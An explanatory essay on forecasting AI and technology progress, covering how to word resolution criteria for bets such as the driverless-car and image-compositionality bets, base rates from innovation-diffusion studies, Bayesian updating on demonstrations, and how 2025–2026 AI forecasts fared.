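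In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a harder milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. To see how the group's views have changed, readers should compare its dates for the same milestone, since "superhuman coder", "Automated Coder" and "superhuman AI researcher" have different definitions.

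ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to test, and counts missing answers as wrong. Under that limit, o3's 87.5% score would have been too expensive to appear, but Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview's equal score would have qualified. A question about when AI would reach 87.5% would therefore resolve to December 2024 without the limit and November 2025 with it. The limit still allows $100 a puzzle on a 100-puzzle test, 20 times what people charged, so a place on the leaderboard doesn't mean a system is economical.

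### A bet on driverless cars

The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have bet $10,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on driverless cars. According to Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if fully autonomous cars are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. The cars must also reach Level 5, the top of a standard scale of automation. Atwood explains that a Level 5 car does all of the driving under all conditions except natural disasters or emergencies.

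Waymo already sells driverless rides in Los Angeles and Phoenix, two of the ten largest cities, so it meets the bet's conditions on commercial availability and location. But its cars are only Level 4, because they drive themselves only in limited areas and conditions. If the bet had specified Level 4, Carmack would already have won. Because it requires Level 5, Atwood could win in 2030 even if millions of people were travelling by driverless taxi every day.

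Some of the terms could still be disputed. They require "zero human attention or interaction" during the journey, which clearly covers the passenger but might also cover remote staff who advise a car when it gets stuck. The San Francisco power cut that stopped many Waymo cars might count as an emergency or as an ordinary driving condition. The terms also don't specify an acceptable failure rate, so Carmack and Atwood could disagree about a car that handles snow safely on all but one journey in a thousand. Atwood's announcement names nobody to settle such questions.

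### A bet on drawing a fox with lipstick

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would learn to combine objects correctly within three years. The best-known model at the time, DALL-E 2, often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

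Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* lists the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced an image that was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen succeeded with three prompts, although he had replaced the people in them with robots because Imagen would not draw people. Another Google model, PARTI, succeeded with two, and with a third on the eleventh image, one more than the terms allowed.

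In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2022) objected to the number of attempts, pointing out that no pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. He also thought that five prompts were too few, and that trying several models and reporting the best one made a lucky pass more likely. But Alexander and Vitor had agreed on ten images beforehand, because DALL-E 2 produced ten at a time. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that he had claimed only "some evidence" of progress, and accepted that five examples could not justify much confidence.

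The number of attempts allowed greatly affects a model's chance of passing. Suppose each image has a 20% chance of being correct. With ten images per prompt, the model has an 89% chance of getting at least one right, and a 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. With one image per prompt, its chance of passing three is only 6%. Marcus was therefore right that winning the bet would not show that a model was dependable, but the agreed terms still entitled Alexander to ten images per prompt.

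Alexander's claim failed for a different reason. Other people who looked at the same images disagreed about whether they were correct. Surge AI, a company that organises human ratings of AI output, asked ten raters, and only the picture of a cat in a top hat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot that was supposed to be a farmer looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

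Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community forecast was 90%. In January 2024 Chen, the founder of Surge AI, credited DALL-E 3 with two of the five prompts, and the question resolved as no. Forecasters had to predict how strictly Chen would judge as well as how much image models would improve.

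By late 2024 the result was close. Alexander scored one set of images from Google's Imagen 3 as correct on three of the five prompts. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scored another set as correct on four, with only four images per prompt. Alexander could not reach Chen to confirm his count, so he waited for the deadline. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o drew all five prompts correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

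In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that AI had mastered the general skill. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them. ChatGPT 4o also failed four times in a row to draw a new scene that included a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and Alexander himself found a long prompt that it got wrong. The bet was a good test of whether image models would improve a great deal, but not of whether they could draw whatever a user described. A better test would have had the judge write new prompts in secret and reveal them on the day of judging.

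### When will a robot be able to do the laundry?

The phrase "be able to" often makes a forecasting question ambiguous. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecaster had decided the prediction was wrong, but then found this "a bit more ambiguous" than expected. A question about laundry would have the same problem, because a robot might be "able to" do it only in a laboratory, for millions of dollars, or with the towels it had practised on.

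*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* requires a robot to do the dishes from start to finish, washing them and stacking them in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. Those conditions rule out a robot that performs only one easy step or works far more slowly than a person. But the offer says the robot must do this "reliably" without giving a number, and it sets no limit on the robot's price.

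All four questions about laundry can share one definition of success. A load is a basket of 20 worn garments of at least five kinds. The robot must wash and dry them in ordinary machines, fold or hang them, and put them away where the owner has asked, within eight hours and without damaging any. During that time, nobody may touch the robot or the clothes, steer the robot remotely or correct its decisions. The deadline for each question is 31 December 2030.

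| | Shown once | At a set price | In unfamiliar homes | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for a yes | One complete load | One complete load at $10 or less | 95 complete loads out of 100, at $10 or less each | 100,000 sales of a model that passed the test in homes |
| Attempts | Any number | Any number, but all count towards the cost | One in each home, and only a model's first test counts | As in the test in homes |
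| Human help before a load | Unlimited | Unlimited, but wages count towards the cost | One hour of setting up in each home | As in the test in homes |
| Clothes and rooms | Makers choose | Makers choose | Tester picks 100 homes, and residents supply the clothes | As in the test in homes |
| Who verifies | Independent engineer in the room | The engineer and an independent accountant | Testing organisation with no ties to the maker | Auditor of the maker's sales |

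The criteria also need a rule for calculating the cost of a load. The accountant could divide the robot's selling price, or the cost of building another if it isn't for sale, by 1,500 loads, about six a week for five years. A $12,000 robot then costs $8 an attempt before electricity and repairs. If it needed five attempts to finish one load, that load would cost at least $40 and the robot would fail. The assumed number of loads matters just as much. A household that does only two loads a week would do about 500 in five years and pay $24 an attempt.

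The test in homes uses 100 loads so that luck is unlikely to decide the result. A robot with a true success rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of completing the 95 loads needed to pass, while one with a true rate of 98% would pass about 98% of the time. If the maker of the 90% robot could run the test ten times and report the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 45%, so only the first test of each model counts. Makers must also register that test in advance, because otherwise they could hide a failed test and call the next one the first.

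For the sales question, the auditor counts only robots that households have paid for and kept for at least 90 days. This excludes gifts, units the maker uses itself and robots returned within that time.

If nobody runs the test in homes, both that question and the sales question resolve as no, even if excellent robots are on sale. The question writer can reduce this risk by getting an organisation to agree to run the test and naming a substitute in case it withdraws. Alexander had no substitute for Chen in 2024. Forecasters should account for any remaining risk in their probabilities.

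### Why adding a condition cannot raise the probability

Each laundry question includes the conditions of the one before it. A robot that passes the test in homes has, along the way, completed at least one load for $10 or less, with independent people watching. Every future in which the answer to a later question is yes is therefore also a future in which the answer to the earlier ones is yes. In symbols, if *A* is the earlier event and *B* is the added condition,

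P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*)

The last factor can't be greater than 1, so making the question stricter can't raise the probability. For the same reason, the stricter question can't reach a 50% chance earlier than the easier one.

People break this rule easily, because a detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one. Suppose a forecaster answers the four laundry questions on different days, with probabilities of 80%, 30%, 20% and 25%. Dividing each number by the one before it gives the probability of the added condition if the earlier ones are met. For sales, that is 25% ÷ 20% = 125%, which is impossible.

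The forecaster can look for the mistake by trying to describe a future in which 100,000 robots count as sold but no model has passed the test in homes. Such a future is impossible under the criteria, but the forecaster may have been imagining a popular robot that needs remote help, which doesn't count. In that case the sales probability is too high. If a robot that passed the test would have a 30% chance of reaching 100,000 sales by the deadline, the sales probability should be 20% × 30% = 6%. If the forecaster instead has good evidence for 25%, such as large orders for a robot that is close to passing, the probability of passing the test must be at least 25% and is probably much higher.

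The rule applies only when the stricter question includes the easier one. If the sales question had asked about any robot advertised for laundry, 25% could have been reasonable. People sometimes buy products that don't work well, as American clinics did with early mammography software. Driverless taxis also went on sale before any car reached Level 5.

Probabilities in the right order can still be wrong. A forecaster who gives 20% to the test in homes and 19% to 100,000 sales obeys the rule but implies that a robot that passes the test is 95% likely to sell that many by the deadline. If the robot passed in November 2030, its maker would have only weeks to build and deliver 100,000 of them, and buyers could not have kept them for 90 days by the deadline.

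## Setting and revising the probability

Once a question has precise terms, a sensible starting point for its probability is a base rate, which is how often or how soon something happened in comparable past cases. Researchers who measured how long many inventions took to spread found averages of decades. But they mostly studied inventions that eventually succeeded, so their results are more useful for estimating when an invention will succeed than whether it will.

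### How long successful inventions took

Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus examined 30 products that created new markets in the United States, from the sewing machine to the optical disc drive (*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, 2002). According to Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, these products took an average of 30 years to get from invention to first sale and another 14 to reach take-off, when sales suddenly begin to grow fast. The personal computer, for example, went on sale in 1974 and took off in 1982, when sales nearly quadrupled to more than three million.

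*Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the dates for all 30 products. CD players took off two years after they went on sale, while electric blankets took 37 years. The median time to takeoff was 10 years, and only five products took off within five years.

Newer products appear to take off faster, partly because of how researchers choose their samples. The seven that went on sale from 1970 onwards took about six years on average, and *Will It Ever Fly?*, a study of household products by Golder and Tellis, also gives a mean of six years for recent ones. But a study published in 2002 could not have included a product that went on sale in 1984 and needed 30 years to take off.

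*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) measured how long 13 technologies took to go from the first laboratory test of a prototype to 20% of their peak number in use, or 20% of peak installed capacity for power stations. The median was 32 years, and the range was from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car.

Bento and Wilson measured how long 16 technologies that supply or use energy took to go from their first continuous commercial production to adoption by 2.5% of their potential market. The mean was 22 years, with a range from 4 years for a method of refining oil to 85 for the stationary steam engine. When they used the earliest reasonable starting date and the latest reasonable end date for each technology, the mean rose to 75 years.

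Two products that appear in all three studies show how much the definitions matter.

| Study | Start | End | Car | Mobile phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayus and colleagues | First sale | Sales take off | 19 years | 3 years |
| Bento and Wilson | Continuous production | 2.5% of potential market | 23 years | 14 years |
| Gross and colleagues | First prototype | 20% of peak number in use | 69 years | 29 years |

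Gross and colleagues were surprised that the car took 69 years. The American market kept growing for most of the century as incomes and the population rose, so the threshold of 20% of the peak was a very large number of cars. Products that are still spreading have the opposite problem, because their current use is counted as their peak. A forecaster therefore has to pick the study whose start and end points are closest to those in the question. Many AI demonstrations are close to a first sale, since companies often release a version of the model within months. A new kind of robot may be much closer to a first prototype.

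The type of product also matters. Gross and colleagues found a median of 27 years for products that replaced an existing one, such as the LCD television, and 35.5 for products that needed a new market. In *Time to get ready* (2018), Bento, Wilson and Anadon tested several possible causes of a shorter early phase in 15 energy technologies. Being a ready substitute, which does a familiar job with existing infrastructure, shortened it more than a lower price or a larger installed capacity did. An AI agent that receives bug reports through the same website as a human programmer is close to a ready substitute. These samples are small, though, and Bento and Wilson had to judge for themselves which technologies counted as ready substitutes.

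### The missing failures

All of these studies left out failures. The products that Agarwal and Bayus chose had all led to "successful and entirely new product markets", in the words of MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*. Gross and colleagues deliberately excluded failed technologies, and Bento and Wilson included only those that had reached a mass market. The Picturephone would have been excluded from all three samples. The average times therefore can't be used to estimate how often inventions fail.

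Bayus and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out failed products, but reply that some of the products in it would once have looked like failures. The electric vacuum cleaner went on sale in 1911, still had negligible sales in the 1920s, and took off in 1934. This is a good reason not to dismiss a slow product too soon, but it doesn't help estimate how many products never take off. They also tested for bias by splitting their sample according to how long the products took to take off and how sharply sales rose. Both groups consisted of successes, so the test could not make up for the missing failures.

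The gap is easy to see when the forecast is split in two:

P(take-off within five years) = P(ever takes off) × P(within five years, given that it ever does)

The 30 products supply only the second factor, 5/30 or 17%. The forecast is 10% if 60% of new products eventually take off, and 3% if only 20% do.

To get a fair sample, researchers have to choose cases before anyone knows how they will turn out. They could list every AI demonstration that companies announced in 2023, decide in advance what would count as wide use, and check each one in 2028, including those that nobody had mentioned since. *Appropriability and the timing of innovation* (Dechenaux, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2003) uses a database that begins before the outcomes were known and covers 805 attempts by companies to commercialise inventions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

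Medicine has a fair sample of promising findings with a long follow-up. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 101 papers, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the promised technologies in published randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were licensed for clinical use, and only one was widely used.

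One success in 101 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%. Some of the other 100 may have needed more time. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports that when a discovery leads to a treatment, the median wait for the first highly cited study in humans is 24 years, which is longer than most of these papers had.

The choice of outcome changes the rate as much as the choice of cases does. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* describes a plan for a similar study of papers from 1995 to 2015, which would count a therapy as a success if it had a positive result in at least one mid-stage trial. The older sample had a success rate of 19% by a comparable standard and 1% by the standard of wide use.

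Most AI software doesn't need clinical trials, so 1% is probably too low a starting point for it. The 17% from the 30 products is too high because it leaves out failures and counts from the first sale. A starting point of 10% for wide use within five years assumes that about 60% of comparable products succeed, and forecasters should record that 60% as a guess.

### Updating on a demonstration

Bayes' rule gives how much new evidence should change a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be widely used for a task within five years, and then a company demonstrates AI doing that task. Suppose also that the chance of seeing such a demonstration by now is 80% if wide use is coming and 20% if it is not.

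Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 lead to wide use, and 80 of those include the demonstration. Of the 900 that don't lead to wide use, 180 also include the demonstration. Now that the demonstration has happened, only the 260 futures that include it are left, and 80 of them lead to wide use. The probability of wide use is therefore 80/260, or 31%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

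odds after = odds before × P(demonstration, if use is coming) / P(demonstration, if it is not)

The odds start at 1 to 9. The demonstration is four times as likely if use is coming as if it is not, so the odds become 4 to 9, which is again a probability of 31%.

Suppose instead that the task was a publicised target, such as a benchmark with a large prize. Companies would work hard to reach it by any available route, so the demonstration might appear in 60% of the futures without wide use. It would be only a third more likely in the futures with wide use (80% against 60%). The demonstration would appear in 80 of the 100 futures with wide use and 540 of the 900 without it, so seeing it would raise the probability only from 10% to 13%.

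The forecaster's most important guess is therefore how often such a demonstration would happen even if the technology did not come into wide use. Forecasters can estimate this by counting how many earlier demonstrations by the same company, or on the same kind of test, led to products. If even the easiest way to pass the test requires the ability that customers need, a pass would be rare without wide use.

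Under the rule, the forecaster must also lower the probability when an expected demonstration fails to appear. In the first example, the demonstration had a 26% chance of appearing. Seeing it would raise the probability from 10% to 31%, and not seeing it would lower the probability to 2.7%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 10% (0.26 × 31% + 0.74 × 2.7%). People who raise their forecast after every success but never lower it when an expected success doesn't appear will end up too confident, even if each increase seems reasonable.

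### Splitting the forecast into price, reliability and adoption

A forecaster who knows more about the case can estimate its parts separately:

P(wide use) = P(price is low enough) × P(reliable enough, given the price) × P(people adopt it, given both)

METR reported in November 2026 that public AI models had reached 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours. Suppose the question is whether, by 31 December 2028, at least a fifth of American software companies with 50 or more employees will use agents weekly for programming tasks that take an engineer eight hours. A company counts only if an attempt and its check together cost less than half of what the engineer would cost, and if it can accept at least 80% of the results without corrections.

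At $120 an hour, the engineer costs $960. Judging by METR's records, a successful attempt typically costs about 3% of that, or $29. If checking takes 27% of the engineer's time, as it did on the GDPval tasks, it adds $259. The total is $288, well under half of $960. The main risk is that long programs take more effort to check than the GDPval work did. A reasonable probability for the price condition is 90%, with a range of 80% to 97%.

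Reliability is less certain. Ramez Naam estimated that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work was only about 12 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take a 40-fold increase, or 5.3 doublings. About 25 months remain, so each doubling can take at most 4.7 months. Horizons on METR's tasks have doubled about every three months. At that pace agents would reach eight hours in about 16 months, but at six months per doubling they would need 32 months and miss the deadline. Nobody knows whether ordinary company work will follow METR's trend, and some company tasks may be impossible as written. A probability of 40%, with a range of 20% to 65%, allows for this uncertainty.

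If agents become that cheap and reliable, adoption could be quick. Programmers don't need a licence to use them, many companies already pay for them, and an agent is close to a ready substitute. But agents might not become reliable enough until the middle of 2028, which would leave companies a few months to change how they assign and review work. These considerations also suggest a probability of about 40%, with a range of 20% to 60%.

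The central estimate is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 14%. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 3%, and multiplying the three highest gives 38%. Those extremes require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so a range of about 5% to 27% is more sensible.

The forecaster can compare this estimate of 14% with the base rate. Only one of the 30 products, the CD player, took off within two years of going on sale. The estimate is much higher than that, but coding agents have already been on sale for some time, and customers can get a better version without buying new equipment. Without such reasons for the difference, the forecaster should move the estimate towards the base rate.

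One easy mistake with this method is to count the demonstration twice. METR's results already influenced the reliability estimate, so the forecaster should not use them to multiply the odds again.

The other mistake is to forget that agents could become widely used without meeting one of the conditions. Many companies might use agents for day-long tasks even if they had to correct half of the results. Suppose such use counted, and there were a 25% chance that enough companies would do this if agents were cheap but still unreliable. That would add 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 13.5 percentage points, and almost double the forecast.

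AI systems can provide a second opinion. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A forecaster can avoid asking for a conditional forecast by asking for two probabilities, one that the price condition will be met and one that both the price and reliability conditions will be met, then dividing the second by the first, as with the laundry questions.

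### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Forecasters can use the record of 2025 and 2026 to check whether they tend to err in one direction. In the survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, the median benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was too high, at 88% compared with a best result of 80.9%.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over a longer period, 18 months, and found larger errors. Todd, a writer who joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. Models reached 94% by September. According to Todd, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated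 progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly on the assumption that finding something new was much harder than answering hard questions with known answers.

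Todd also gives two technical reasons why the forecasts were too slow. The first is that AI began to improve faster in 2024, but Todd's early forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old and new trends. The second is that Todd had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. Starting from 2%, five gains of two percentage points bring a score to 12%, while five doublings of the odds bring it to about 40%. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to about 40% during the year the survey covered.

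Forecasts about use and money had a more mixed record.

| Forecast | Typical forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
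| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |
| Effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect | No large effect | Todd |

Revenue forecasts were too low, like many of the benchmark forecasts. Part of the error in the 2025 survey came from its starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on old data for OpenAI and should have been about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given too low a forecast, at $19.2 billion.

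But forecasters did not underestimate everything outside the benchmarks. They overestimated how worried the public would become, and most were right that the wider economy would hardly change. These results are compatible with the revenue figures, because $100 billion a year is very large for two young companies but only about a thousandth of the world's output. Customers can also start paying for a tool long before they reorganise their work around it.

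Some well-known people made the opposite mistake and expected AI to change work sooner than it did. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions. The only correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four wrong ones were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", so its sample overrepresents bold claims. But Todd also found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

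The record therefore supports raising forecasts of benchmark scores and AI sales that rely on older, slower trends. It gives much less reason to expect quick changes in employment or GDP. Even for scores and sales, the misses are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same unexpectedly fast improvement in models probably raised many benchmark scores and revenue together. Ten forecasts that were too low may amount to only one or two independent errors. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after correcting for the faster trend at the end of 2025. A forecaster who has already made that correction should not correct for the same mistake again.

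### What should change the estimate later

After making a forecast, forecasters have to decide which news should change it. Much of the news about a demonstration looks like good evidence that wide use is coming, but it would appear either way.

| Should change the estimate | Should change it little |
|---|---|
| Another team gets the same result on inputs it chose | The original team repeats it under the same conditions |
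| The cost per success falls, with checking included | One seller cuts its price, perhaps at a loss |
| People use the system with nobody supervising it | The company releases a longer video |
| Customers renew at full price | People sign up for free trials, or companies announce plans to buy |

Bayes' rule can rank these signs too. The forecast was 13% after the demonstration of a publicised target. Suppose another team would repeat the result within a year in 90% of the futures with wide use and 45% of those without it. A repetition then doubles the odds and raises the forecast to 23%. Suppose also that most early customers would renew in 60% of the futures with wide use but only 10% of the others. If most renew, the forecast rises from 23% to 64%. If they don't, it falls to about 12%. Renewals are much stronger evidence here because customers who have used a product know its faults, and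 few would keep paying for one that doesn't work.

It can be hard for outsiders to judge how much supervision a system gets. Waymo's cars, for instance, have nobody at the wheel but rely on remote staff when they get stuck. A forecaster should ask how many people support each system and whether that number is falling, because one remote worker for every two robots may cost nearly as much as having people do the job.

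Researchers disagree about how much lower prices help sales take off. Golder and Tellis found that many household products took off when they cost about $1,000, $500 or $100. But Agarwal told MIT Sloan Management Review that price is "unimportant in causing sales in the market to take off". In all 30 markets that Agarwal and Bayus studied, the number of competing firms rose before sales did, and they think these firms attracted buyers mainly by improving the product. Sales of turbojet engines grew even though the price was rising. A later study by Bayus and colleagues found that price and the number of firms affect each other, since new firms push prices down and rapidly falling prices discourage other firms from entering.

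A forecaster can therefore treat a lower cost per success as evidence about the price condition, and look separately for rival firms entering the market. But these studies cover only successful products, so they can't show how often many firms enter a market and hardly anyone buys. This means the arrival of rivals is probably a weaker sign than it appears.

Slow early sales are also weaker evidence of failure than they seem. If 60% of products eventually take off, and they take as long as the 30 American products did, a new product has a 10% chance of taking off in its first five years. If it doesn't, its chance of taking off in the next five rises to 24%, because 11 of the 30 took off between their sixth and tenth years. If it still hasn't taken off after ten years, its chance for the next five drops to 9%. These numbers depend on a small sample and on the 60% figure, which is a guess, but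 a few disappointing early years should not by themselves make a forecaster give up on a product.

Forecasters benefit from deciding in advance how each result would change their forecast, because once the news arrives they can easily find reasons to keep the old one. In the example of day-long programming tasks, agents that are just on track for the deadline would succeed 80% of the time on company tasks of about 80 minutes by the end of 2027. If agents had instead reached that success rate on two-hour tasks, the length of task they can handle would need to double only every six months to meet the deadline. The forecaster might then raise the reliability estimate from 40% to 65%, which would lift the whole forecast from 14% to 23%. If they had reached it only on 30-minute tasks, that length would need to double every three months. Lowering the reliability estimate to 20% would then cut the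 forecast to 7%.
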